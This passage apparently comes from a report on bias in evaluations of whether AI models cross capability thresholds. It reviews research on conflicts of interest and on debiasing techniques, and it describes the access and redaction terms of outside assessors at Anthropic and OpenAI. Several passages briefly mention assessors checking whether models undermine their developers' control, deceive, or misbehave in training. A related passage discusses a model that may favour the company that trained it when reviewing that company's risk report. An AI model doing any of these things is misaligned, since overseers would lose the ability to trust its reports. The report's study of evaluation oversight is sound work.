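The plants also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the typical difference between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, presumably because the regulator could now identify them.

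It's hard to tell which change mattered most, because every plant in the new arrangement got all of them. To separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and back-checks, the researchers would have needed eight groups, one for each combination, with only about 59 plants in each. The bonus for accuracy started a year after the other changes, which gives a hint about its effect, but by then auditors had also had a year to learn that someone might check their work.

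The parts may also depend on each other, so a regulator who copied only one might get much less than the full effect. Random assignment stops a plant from rewarding a lenient auditor with repeat business, but a lazy auditor could still invent the readings. Back-checks catch invented readings, but if plants still chose and paid their auditors, an auditor might risk being caught to keep the client.

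Many of the Gujarat auditors must have known that their numbers were false, so the experiment is much better evidence about dishonesty than about sincere bias. That kind of dishonesty is rarely possible in threshold decisions about AI models, because the people making them usually have no true measurement to hide.

### Experts who favoured their own side

Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, studied sincere bias among people whose opinions affect how long offenders stay locked up. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same four case files of sex offenders. They led some of the experts to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence, and each expert briefly met a lawyer from that side before scoring the files.

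The experts used two standard scales. One is a checklist for psychopathy, which requires judging traits such as lack of remorse. The other predicts reoffending mostly from recorded facts, such as age and previous convictions. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations on the checklist and 0.42 on the reoffending scale.

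If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.85 means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 percent of the time. The figure would be about 62 percent for a gap of 0.42 and 50 percent without any bias. The larger gap on the more subjective scale fits Kunda's account of motivated reasoning.

Murrie and colleagues had no group working for a neutral party, so they couldn't tell whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's scored too low, or both. The averages also don't mean that every expert was biased. But the experiment is still a reason not to assume that conflicts of interest always make evaluators too lenient, because the prosecution's experts, whose side wanted a finding of danger, gave higher scores on average than the defence's.

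The experiments by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, described earlier, showed that people believed their own biased assessments. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore describe a test of this kind in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002). Participants estimated the value of an invented company, some as the seller's auditor and others as the buyer's. The researchers then asked for a private estimate and offered a reward for matching the value that impartial experts had put on the company. The sellers' auditors still gave estimates 30 percent higher on average than the buyers' auditors did. If they had only been saying what their client wanted to hear, they should have stopped once they were paid to be accurate.

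Those participants were students, but the same article describes a test in which 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest firms read five ambiguous accounting cases. Auditors who imagined that the company in the case had hired them were on average 30 percent more likely to approve its accounts than those who imagined working for another company that did business with it.

No client paid anyone in that test, and no auditor could lose future work, but being on someone's side, even in imagination, was enough to bias judgments. An outside evaluator who takes no money from a developer therefore avoids one source of bias but may still have others.

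### Who pays for a credit rating

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors used to pay for ratings. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. Between those changes, the two agencies often rated the same bond while its issuer paid Moody's and investors paid Standard & Poor's.

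Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, found that Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors were still paying it. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Its ratings rose only for bonds where it had more to gain from being generous, either because it expected higher fees or because the borrower was weaker. If Standard & Poor's had become more optimistic about the economy, we'd expect its ratings to rise for all bonds.

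Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied a case that looks more like a decision about an AI capability threshold. They examined 916 collateralized debt obligations, which are bundles of loans and bonds that banks divide into layers and sell. A major rating agency used a mathematical model to calculate how much of each bundle qualified for AAA, the top rating, and its staff could then adjust that amount.

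Rating agency staff often made a debt bundle's AAA layer larger than their model implied. The bundles with the smallest AAA layers under the model got the largest upward adjustments, and Griffin and Tang couldn't explain the adjustments well by other likely causes. Bundles with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. Experts can reasonably overrule a model that leaves something out, but good reasons to do so shouldn't be most common where the model's answer is most inconvenient. Researchers could look for the same pattern in threshold decisions by checking whether evaluators discount test scores most heavily when the scores are furthest above the threshold.

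Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* that as a third credit rating agency, Fitch, gained business, the two older agencies gave higher ratings that predicted defaults less accurately. AI developers can now choose among several outside evaluators, who might compete for access by being pleasant to work with.

Other research found no harm from issuers' payments. Covitz and Harrison (2003), in *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation*, reasoned that an agency protecting a client would delay bad news, so bond prices would fall well before the downgrade. They examined about 2,000 rating changes and concluded that the agencies cared mainly about their reputations. The study predates the worst of the ratings that Griffin and Tang examined. Misleading corporate ratings were also easier to spot, because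 investors knew much more about large companies than about bundles of loans. Outsiders know even less about an unreleased AI model than investors knew about those loans.

### Audit fees

The evidence on audit fees is much less clear. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) reported that companies that bought more consulting and other services from their auditor showed more signs of manipulating their profits. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) then found that much of this link depended on how researchers adjusted for company performance.

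DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied 1,158 companies in financial trouble and found no link between what a company paid its auditor, either for non-audit services or in total, and whether the auditor warned that the company might fail. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) compared companies that later had to correct their accounts with companies that didn't, and found no consistent link between these corrections and the non-audit services that had most worried American legislators. Companies that bought tax advice from their auditor had fewer corrections, possibly because the auditor learned more about them.

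These null results don't contradict the experiments. The studies compare clients who pay more with clients who pay less, but all of these clients choose and pay their auditor. Like the study by Reynolds and Francis, they therefore can't detect leniency toward paying clients in general. Researchers in Gujarat found a very large effect because they compared auditors paid by the plants with auditors paid by someone else.

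The null results may still be reassuring about auditors, who can be sued and lose clients over a bad opinion, but AI evaluators have little experience of either.

The auditing research on other services may soon matter for AI too. Anthropic works with the consulting company Accenture as an evaluator, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and the two companies also have a multi-year commercial partnership, announced in December 2025. The partnership gives Accenture a reason to keep Anthropic happy, although the evidence from auditing suggests it may do no harm, or may even make Accenture better informed.

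### Incentives inside a developer

Many employees of AI companies own shares in them. Suppose an evaluator owns $2 million in shares, and deciding that a model crosses a threshold would delay its release and cut the company's value by 1 percent. The decision would cost the evaluator $20,000. Wrongly deciding that the model is below the threshold could also cost them money, if the model caused a disaster that cut the company's value by 30 percent. But if the mistake raises the chance of that disaster by only 0.1 percentage points, their expected loss is $600. The public would suffer most of the harm from a disaster, and the share price would reflect very little of that harm in advance.

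Senior people usually own more of their company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of its founders, helps make the decisions in its full risk reports. He wrote in January 2026 that all the founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. The pledge weakens their personal financial motive, but founders presumably want their company to succeed for other reasons too.

If a rival is about to release a similar model, a developer that delays its own release by a month may lose customers without making anyone safer, since people can use the rival's model instead. This argument against delay is legitimate, but it also serves the developer's interests, so it is hard to tell when someone is using it honestly.

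Day to day, evaluators may care more about their colleagues' approval than about money, since they sit near the people who would have to postpone a launch. METR raised a version of this problem in its May review of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had contacted employees about their worrying survey answers, and METR thought people might feel more pressure to sound reassuring in a conversation than in a survey. METR had no reason to believe that Anthropic had pushed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

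A conflict of interest doesn't decide the outcome of an evaluation. Anthropic declared its threshold for automated AI research met while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It's difficult to say which answer the incentives favoured, because investors may have disliked the safety obligations that came with the declaration or liked the evidence that Anthropic's models were very capable.

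### METR's terms at Anthropic

METR has worked under several different agreements with Anthropic in 2026. METR says it is funded by donations and doesn't take money from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free access to their models. It also can't accept donations from employees of the leading AI companies. The terms on access and publication therefore matter more than payment.

In May, METR published a review that found Anthropic's case about automated research inadequate. The two organisations had a mutual nondisclosure agreement for the review. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, and METR could say if it had. Anthropic could also veto publication, which METR said was because the review process was still a pilot. Anthropic used neither power. It also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide. METR said it wanted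 future agreements to allow redactions but no veto.

A veto can affect what a reviewer writes even when nobody uses it. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements in March and a draft in April, then prepared two final versions. In the second, METR took account of corrections that Anthropic planned to make, and left out one significant criticism and one minor one. This is not unusual, since auditors also let clients fix mistakes before giving an opinion. METR published both versions, which let readers see what had changed, and told them to prefer the original.

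By the time METR studied Anthropic's acceleration, it had the terms it wanted. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose the redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material. Anthropic made extensive redactions, which it plausibly described as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR freely published its main conclusions about risk and listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

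Redactions mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four developers. Except where the report noted otherwise, none of the missing information was important to METR's conclusions. The difference is probably due to the subject, since competitors would want to see evidence of how a company speeds up its research. Outsiders may therefore have the most trouble checking the threshold for automated AI research.

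Anthropic had more control over the summaries of METR's tests in its system cards. For Mythos 5.2, METR worked under an unpaid agreement and wrote the first draft. Anthropic could then edit the text, and METR approved the final version. METR (2026) had used the same procedure for Mythos 5.1 in September. That assessment relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, though METR also ran a few tests.

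METR stood by the final wording when it approved it, but might not have chosen it. Different defensible wordings can leave readers with very different impressions, as in the dispute over a factor of two. METR could publish its first drafts to show whether Anthropic's edits usually made the findings sound better, worse or merely clearer.

In October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. EconoTimes (2026), in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, reports that Anthropic gave them equipment and office space and can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

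Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part fairly well. The operational part is more doubtful, because a team that works in Anthropic's offices, on Anthropic's computers, with free use of Anthropic's models, can't do that work if Anthropic withdraws access.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges replies that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. He also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant who lived with or was dating someone under audit would normally have to step aside.

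METR can't force Anthropic to do anything, as Gyges says, but it can still be a check if people read what it publishes, and it has repeatedly embarrassed Anthropic in public. The concern about its social ties is harder to dismiss, given how little it took to sway the forensic experts. So far, METR has also agreed with Anthropic that the risks it reviewed were low. Nobody knows how well the arrangement would work if METR thought a model was dangerous and Anthropic wanted to release it the following week.

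### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with four organisations:

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms or arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a second study of its monitoring planned | METR sets its own priorities within the access agreed |
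| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks; no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will examine at least one. The full findings go to a safety committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind the company, and Transluce can take complaints directly to the committee.

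Apollo Research agreed not to publish what OpenAI employees told it in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its limits publicly as essential. Such explanations help readers judge how much to trust a report, but readers still can't see what is missing.

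Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to give embedded evaluators employee-level access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers said that OpenAI's programme fell far short of this, and Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought OpenAI was retreating from its promise.

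The four pilots concern how models behave and how well OpenAI controls them. None is mainly about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, so OpenAI's leaders will still make threshold decisions with little more outside scrutiny than before.

According to a report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned the idea down. Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, invested in Goodfire in 2025. An evaluator might hope that one company will buy it while another already owns part of it, and it's hard to say which way that would bias its findings.

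### Claude as a reviewer

Anthropic has also published a review in which its own model, Claude, assessed the company's risk report. Claude owns no shares and has no career to protect, but Anthropic trained it, and the person who runs such a review chooses which files to provide and how to word the request. The report also assesses the risk from Claude models, so the reviewer is either one of those models or closely related to them.

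Training could make such a review too lenient or too critical. A model that learned to please its users may overlook problems in a user's document, while one that learned to find faults may list many trivial ones. Repeating the review wouldn't remove either bias. Agreement between Claude and Anthropic's staff is weaker confirmation than agreement between Anthropic and someone it didn't train.

An AI reviewer has one big advantage over a human one, in that Anthropic can repeat the review under different conditions. It could replace its own name in the report with a competitor's and compare the verdicts. If Claude called the reasoning adequate in 80 of 100 reviews under Anthropic's name but in only 60 of 100 under the competitor's, that would be good evidence of favouritism, because chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. A developer could run this test in an afternoon, whereas Murrie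 and colleagues had to recruit and mislead more than a hundred experts.

### Rewards for finding danger

People outside AI companies have incentives too. According to its *Updates*, METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months before August 2026, for work that includes tracking self-improving AI and investigating incidents. Raising that much would probably be harder if the problem it studies had turned out to be minor. Apollo Research offers a monitoring product, Watcher, so it could benefit if people believed developers' monitoring was weak. Bloggers get more readers by calling a safety claim indefensible than by calling it about right.

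Critics of AI companies rarely discuss these incentives as carefully as they discuss the companies' own. The forensic experts' judgments are a good reason to take these incentives seriously. Experts who thought they worked for the prosecution found more danger than those who thought they worked for the defence, even though they had no more to gain.

METR doesn't seem to always find danger. It agreed in May and November that the risks under review were low, and it said that its 2025 finding that AI tools slowed programmers was out of date. Even so, METR employs people who chose the job because they worry about AI, and that worry may affect what they notice. The clearest test would be to give the same evidence to evaluators with different employers and funders, as Murrie and colleagues did when they gave all their participants the same four files.

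Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can judge both the company and the evaluator. This would expose an evaluator who is too friendly to the company, which is Cotra's main concern, and should work equally well on one who exaggerates the risk. It works badly when a company redacts most of the important evidence, as Anthropic did a few weeks after she wrote.

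### Do insiders know best?

Developers can correctly reply that their own staff understand the models much better than any visitor does. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) concedes this by arguing that outsiders need the same access as employees, because testing only a model's final version would have missed recent incidents that began much earlier in its development. Outsiders had also underestimated how much AI was speeding up research.

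A biased expert can be more accurate than an impartial outsider. Suppose the evidence supports a risk estimate of 8 percent. Expert insiders' estimates average 4 percent, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, while outsiders' average 8 percent, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The mean squared error, which is the square of the bias plus the square of the standard deviation, is 4² + 1² = 17 for one insider and 0² + 5² = 25 for one outsider. A developer that can ask only one person would therefore do better to ask the insider.

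The answer changes when several people's judgments are averaged. If five outsiders make independent errors, the error of their average falls to 25/5 = 5, while the average of five insiders who share the same bias still has an error of 16 + 1/5 = 16.2. The errors of outsiders who trained together, share an office and read the same blogs won't be fully independent, so the real gain would be smaller.

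A developer can get an outsider's verdict and still make use of its employees' knowledge. In its study of the acceleration, METR drew on Anthropic's staff and data but reached its own conclusion, and its public description was less reassuring than Anthropic's had been.

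## Trials of training and reasoning techniques for individuals

A developer can also try to make its existing evaluators less biased, which costs much less than changing who employs or pays them. *Mitigating cognitive bias to improve organizational decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2025) distinguishes debiasing people from changing how a decision is presented, which can help them without changing how they think.

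Warning people about a bias is the easiest remedy, but it doesn't seem to reduce anchoring. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) describes research from 1996 in which neither a prize for the best estimate nor a warning that included the direction of the bias made any difference. Evaluators who know about anchoring may therefore be no less prone to it.

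Other techniques look more promising, but the evidence varies a lot in quality. Researchers have tested one on professionals at work and others on auditors and intelligence analysts working through cases, while most of the evidence on training comes from students.

### Considering the opposite

With this technique, people think of reasons why a number might be wrong before they give their own estimate. If the selective accessibility theory of anchoring is right, this should help by bringing to mind facts that don't fit the anchor.

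Mussweiler and colleagues tested it on 60 German car mechanics and dealers, who thought they were talking to an ordinary customer. The customer was an experimenter with a ten-year-old Opel, who asked whether a small dent was worth repairing. He said he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 marks, or in other cases about 5,000, and asked whether this was too high or too low. With half of the experts, he added that a friend disagreed with his figure, and asked what argued against it. All the experts then estimated the car's value, with the car in front of them:

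| | Average estimate after hearing 2,800 | Average estimate after hearing 5,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not asked for counterarguments | 2,520 | 3,563 | 1,043 |
| Asked for counterarguments | 2,783 | 3,130 | 347 |

Asking for counterarguments reduced the gap by two-thirds. Each group had only 15 experts, so the true reduction could be much smaller or larger. The friend's opinion may also have helped reduce the gap, because it was a second opinion that pointed the same way as the counterarguments. Among experts who heard the high figure, those who gave more arguments against it tended to give lower estimates. This suggests that the arguments themselves mattered, but the link was only marginally significant and didn't appear among experts who heard the low figure.

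The experts came up with an average of 2.7 arguments against the high figure and 1.3 against the low one, which was closer to what they thought the car was worth. Asking for a long list of arguments can backfire, because someone who struggles to think of a tenth objection may take the difficulty as a sign that little was wrong with the original number.

In a second experiment, Mussweiler and colleagues asked 31 students about German politics, for example how likely Chancellor Kohl was to win the next election. Students who had to list reasons he would win gave higher estimates, and those who had to list reasons he wouldn't gave lower ones. But the gap between students who saw a high anchor and those who saw a low one didn't shrink significantly in either group. Listing arguments seems to push estimates in the direction of the arguments, and to reduce anchoring only when they point away from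 the anchor.

Correcting for an anchor is a problem if the anchor was right, as the estimate for the previous model may be. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge that people who correct for an influence that doesn't exist may make an accurate judgment less accurate.

An evaluator who started from the 1 percent estimate for the previous model could write down two or three reasons why 1 percent might be too low for the new one, then make a fresh estimate before signing the threshold decision. Nobody has tested this on threshold decisions.

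### Writing the case against a conclusion

Auditors often have to put their reasoning in writing, and Koonce (1990), in *Belief perseverance in audit analytical review*, found that this can change what they believe. She gave auditors a case in which a client's gross margin had changed unusually, along with a possible innocent cause. Auditors who wrote an explanation of how that cause could be responsible came to believe in it more, while those who wrote a counterexplanation, arguing that it wasn't responsible, came to believe in it less.

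Based on Koonce's result, explaining in a write-up why a model falls below a threshold could make evaluators more confident that it does, even if the explanation is only a plausible first draft.

When auditors wrote both an explanation and a counterexplanation, whichever they wrote second seemed to have more influence. Koonce also found that starting with the counterexplanation was significantly harder. Both results suggest that an evaluator should explain the conclusion first and then argue against it. However, Chung (1997), in *An examination of methods of improving audit judgment*, found on a different auditing task that the arguments people wrote first had more influence, so the best order is still unclear.

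Chung also tested whether arguing against a judgment makes it more accurate. Participants audited a company's inventory, and some had to argue against their first judgment before giving a final one. Inaccurate judgments became more accurate, but accurate ones became less so. Some of the loss in accuracy is unavoidable, since someone who starts with exactly the right answer can only make it worse by changing it.

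Whether the technique helps overall depends on how often people are wrong without it. Suppose it fixes 40 percent of wrong judgments and spoils 20 percent of right ones. If 50 out of 100 first judgments are wrong, it fixes 20 and spoils 10, so the number of errors falls to 40. If only 10 are wrong, it fixes 4 and spoils 18, so the number of errors rises to 24. A developer doesn't know how often its evaluators are wrong, so it can't tell whether the technique would reduce their errors or add to them.

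Considering alternative explanations can also weaken a justified suspicion. Heiman (1990) examined how the number and strength of alternatives affect auditors' belief that an error caused an unusual figure. If most of the alternatives are innocent, an auditor who has correctly spotted an error may come to doubt it. Conversely, according to *Comment on 'The Effects of Interference and Availability from Hypotheses'* (1997), auditors who focused on a supplied list made up mostly of errors tended to think an error more likely. Whoever writes the list can therefore influence the auditor's judgment.

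An evaluator using this technique would finish the draft, write the strongest case for the opposite verdict, and then estimate the probability again. They would do this whether the draft verdict was "above the threshold" or "below". The technique is untested in model evaluation, and an evaluator in a hurry could easily write a few weak objections and dismiss them, much as Mocadlo's hurried auditors skimped on the subjective task.

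### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have a technique for reducing confirmation bias called the analysis of competing hypotheses, which both the American and British governments include in their guides for analysts. The analyst draws a table with the possible explanations as columns and the evidence as rows, rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation, and then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it.

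The last step is odd because it ignores evidence in favour of an explanation. Suppose "the model is dangerous" predicts nine out of ten test results very well but conflicts badly with the tenth. "The model is safe" is consistent with the first nine results but gives no reason to expect them, and it conflicts slightly with the tenth. The technique would favour "safe", even though "dangerous" explains far more of the evidence.

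Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested the technique on 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months in the job. Half of them, chosen at random, took a half-day course in the technique and had to use it to solve a problem. The other half could solve the problem however they liked.

The analysts had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man came from. They knew each tribe's share of the population. They also had 12 pieces of evidence, such as the language he spoke, and knew how common each characteristic was in each tribe. The right answer was the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46 percent.

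| | Used the technique | Used any method |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all the relevant evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well the evidence distinguished between tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The technique made analysts more thorough but not noticeably more accurate. Random guessing would be right a quarter of the time, so neither group did well. The groups were too small to rule out a moderate benefit or harm.

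The third row of the table may explain why the extra thoroughness didn't help. The Acanda tribe made up 5 percent of the population, and the correct probability for it was 8 percent, or 1.6 times its share. The Conda made up 30 percent, and the correct probability for them was 46 percent, or about 1.5 times their share. The evidence alone therefore supported the two tribes about equally, and an analyst had to use the population shares to see that the man was much more likely to be Conda. The technique has no step for this, and most analysts who used it left the shares out.

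The analysts also had to state a probability for each tribe. Those who used the technique more often broke the rules of probability, such as the rule that the probabilities of all the possibilities must add up to 100 percent. Their answers were also marginally less accurate.

Dhami and colleagues describe a more favourable result from a 2008 study of only 24 people. The technique reduced confirmation bias among people with no experience of analysis, but it didn't help experienced people, partly because they were less biased to begin with.

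These results are a reason not to copy the technique unchanged, but listing several explanations and comparing the evidence with each could still be useful. An evaluator who sees a surprisingly high score could list real ability, cheating and leaked questions as possible explanations. The evaluator would then ask how common each one is and how likely it is to produce this score, and would count evidence for it as well as against it. This version is closer to a correct calculation than the one the analysts learned, but no one has tested it on threshold decisions either.

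### Training people to avoid bias

The techniques above take effort each time. If training worked well enough, people would make less biased judgments without following a special procedure.

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested two kinds of training, with funding from an American intelligence research agency. Paid volunteers in Pittsburgh either watched a 30-minute video about three biases or spent about an hour playing a computer game about them. In one of the games, the player looks for a missing neighbour and makes decisions that tend to bring out the biases. At the end of each level, the game explains the biases, shows players how biased their decisions were and gives them practice questions.

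The volunteers took tests of bias before the training, right after it, and again two or three months later. The table gives the average reduction in standard deviations:

| | Right after training | Two or three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias, game | 1.09 | 0.58 |
| Confirmation bias, video | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Anchoring, game | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Anchoring, video | 0.80 | 0.66 |

Players also improved on kinds of confirmation bias that the game hadn't covered. The game reduced confirmation bias more than the video did, although the video was better, at least at first, at teaching people to recognise and name the biases. Avoiding a bias is evidently a different skill from knowing its name, so a quiz on definitions would be a poor test of whether an evaluator's training had worked.

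These figures probably overstate the benefit, because Morewedge and colleagues had no untrained group and people can improve simply by taking similar tests again. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) describes another experiment in which people who watched an unrelated video were also less biased eight weeks later, though they improved less than people who played the games. Korteling and colleagues also considered the anchoring test too unreliable to support any conclusion.

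### From the classroom to a real decision

People who know they are being tested for bias may be more guarded than they would be at work. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, avoided this problem by hiding the test. They offered the missing-neighbour game to graduate business students in Paris as free training in managerial decisions. The test was a business case that the students had to solve in one of their ordinary classes, and nobody told them it was connected to the game.

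In the case, the head of a motor racing team must decide whether to race on a cold day. The potential winnings make racing attractive, but the engine is almost certain to fail at that temperature. Students could discover this only by comparing two graphs, one of races with engine failures and one of races without. The case is based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

Of the 108 students who hadn't yet had the training, 72 percent chose to race, compared with 59 percent of the 182 who had been trained. Racing was the wrong choice, and trained students were about 19 percent less likely to make it (some copies of the article give 29 percent, which doesn't match the article's figures). The gap of 13 percentage points has a rough 95 percent confidence interval of 2 to 24 points. The effect was not significantly weaker among students who had played the game more than six weeks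 earlier.

Students chose their own training dates, so the more capable ones might have signed up earlier. The trained students did score higher on a test of whether people stop to question an intuitive answer, though the training itself could have caused this. To address the problem, Sellier and colleagues looked only at students who trained within three days before or after the case, who should be more alike. The gap was even larger among these students, at 48 percent against 73 percent.

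A more serious limitation for threshold decisions is that the right answer in the case was the cautious one. The training also made students less confident in their choices, and hesitancy alone would have made them more likely to withdraw from the race. Their written reasons suggest that they did look less for evidence that supported racing. But without a second case in which racing was the right choice, it's hard to know how much of the improvement came from better reasoning and how much from caution. An evaluator who became more hesitant might have fewer misses but more false alarms.

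*Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent trial with 71 experts whose work is much closer to an evaluator's. They assess the risk of disasters such as floods, nuclear accidents and terrorism for a European government, and they made up more than half of all such analysts in the country. The training took about 40 minutes and consisted of a short lecture and a group exercise based on the same racing case.

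The analysts were less biased than a comparison group of master's students on questions about both national risks and general topics, and the two groups improved by about the same amount. After the training, the analysts still gave biased answers to more than a third of the questions. Everyone received the training and took the second test straight afterwards, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Nobody knows whether the improvement lasted or affected the analysts' real risk assessments.

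Heerma van Voss and colleagues also asked people how biased they were compared with others. Their answers were unrelated to their actual bias. A developer that offered training only to evaluators who thought they needed it would therefore probably miss many who did need it.

### What reviews say about training

Korteling and colleagues searched for studies that followed people for at least two weeks after training or tested them on realistic decisions unrelated to the training. They found only 12, and only the experiment with the racing case met their standard for realistic decisions. None followed people for more than about three months. They concluded that there is too little evidence that debiasing training substantially improves real-life decisions. They suspect that people may learn a trick, such as looking for a counterexample when a question has a certain form, without changing how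 they normally think.

The newest meta-analysis, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025), covers 54 randomised trials with a total of 10,941 students. Training had a modest effect, reducing bias by an average of 0.26 standard deviations compared with control groups (confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen trained student would do better than a randomly chosen untrained one about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if training did nothing. This effect is much smaller than the before-and-after results from the games.

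Even this average may be too high. Swaryandini and colleagues judged that every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias in its methods, and there were some signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished.

Before a round of evaluations, evaluators could spend an hour on training that gives them feedback on their judgments, and repeat it every couple of months. The training takes so little time that even a small benefit might justify it. But no one has tested whether it improves threshold decisions, so a developer shouldn't treat a certificate of training as evidence that an evaluator is unbiased.

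### Checklists and reflection in medicine

Doctors face a similar problem to evaluators, since a first impression of a patient can affect how they interpret later symptoms. One remedy is a checklist, which might remind a doctor to consider dangerous conditions that are easy to overlook. Another is deliberate reflection, in which the doctor writes down which findings support the first diagnosis, which contradict it, and which expected findings are missing, then does the same for other possible diagnoses.

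In *Debiasing Health-Related Judgments and Decision Making*, Ludolph and Schulz (2018) reviewed attempts to reduce bias in health decisions and found that most were partially successful. They said one of the main challenges was making such remedies work better in real-life settings. Trials aimed at improving diagnostic accuracy have had mixed results, whether they gave doctors tools such as checklists, taught them about biases or taught them strategies for avoiding biases. A systematic review of 17 of these trials found that none looked at decisions in an actual clinic.

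Medicine should be a fairly easy field for such techniques. Researchers can write cases with a known diagnosis, and doctors see many patients with the same disease, so a good checklist can draw on long experience of what people tend to miss. Evaluators have much less of this experience. A checklist based on past mistakes, such as the bug that limited how much text some of Anthropic's models could process, would help them catch the same mistake again but might not help them catch a new one.

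The step of deliberate reflection that deals with missing findings could be the most useful for evaluators. Before signing, an evaluator who thinks a model is below a threshold would write down what else should be true if it is, such as experts failing at the same steps with the model as without it, and then check whether anyone had looked for this evidence. Researchers haven't tested this step in model evaluation.

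### Imagining failure in advance

In a premortem, people about to carry out a plan imagine that it has already failed and write down why. It resembles a counterexplanation, except that people start by accepting that something went wrong, which may make it easier to raise doubts about a plan their boss supports.

Researchers have mainly measured whether premortems help people think of more problems and lower their confidence in a plan. They know much less about whether premortems improve decisions. Lower confidence is an improvement only for people who were too confident. For example, if the evidence supports an 8 percent chance that a model is dangerous and an evaluator already believes that, a vivid story about a disaster might raise the estimate to 15 percent without adding any evidence.

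An evaluator could reduce this problem by imagining both kinds of mistake. Before signing, they would suppose that a year has passed and someone has used the model to make a weapon, and write down which result the team had explained away. They would then suppose instead that the model turned out to be harmless and the safeguards had blocked a year of useful medical research, and write down which result had alarmed the team for no good reason. This version is untested too, and the first story may outweigh the second, because most people find it much easier to imagine an attack than a year of slightly slower research.

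## Trials of changes to procedure

Training and reasoning techniques work only if each evaluator uses them properly. A developer can also change what evaluators see, when they commit to a rule, and who checks their work. Most evidence on such changes concerns forensic examiners, medical researchers, intelligence analysts, and auditors.

### Hiding what graders don't need to know

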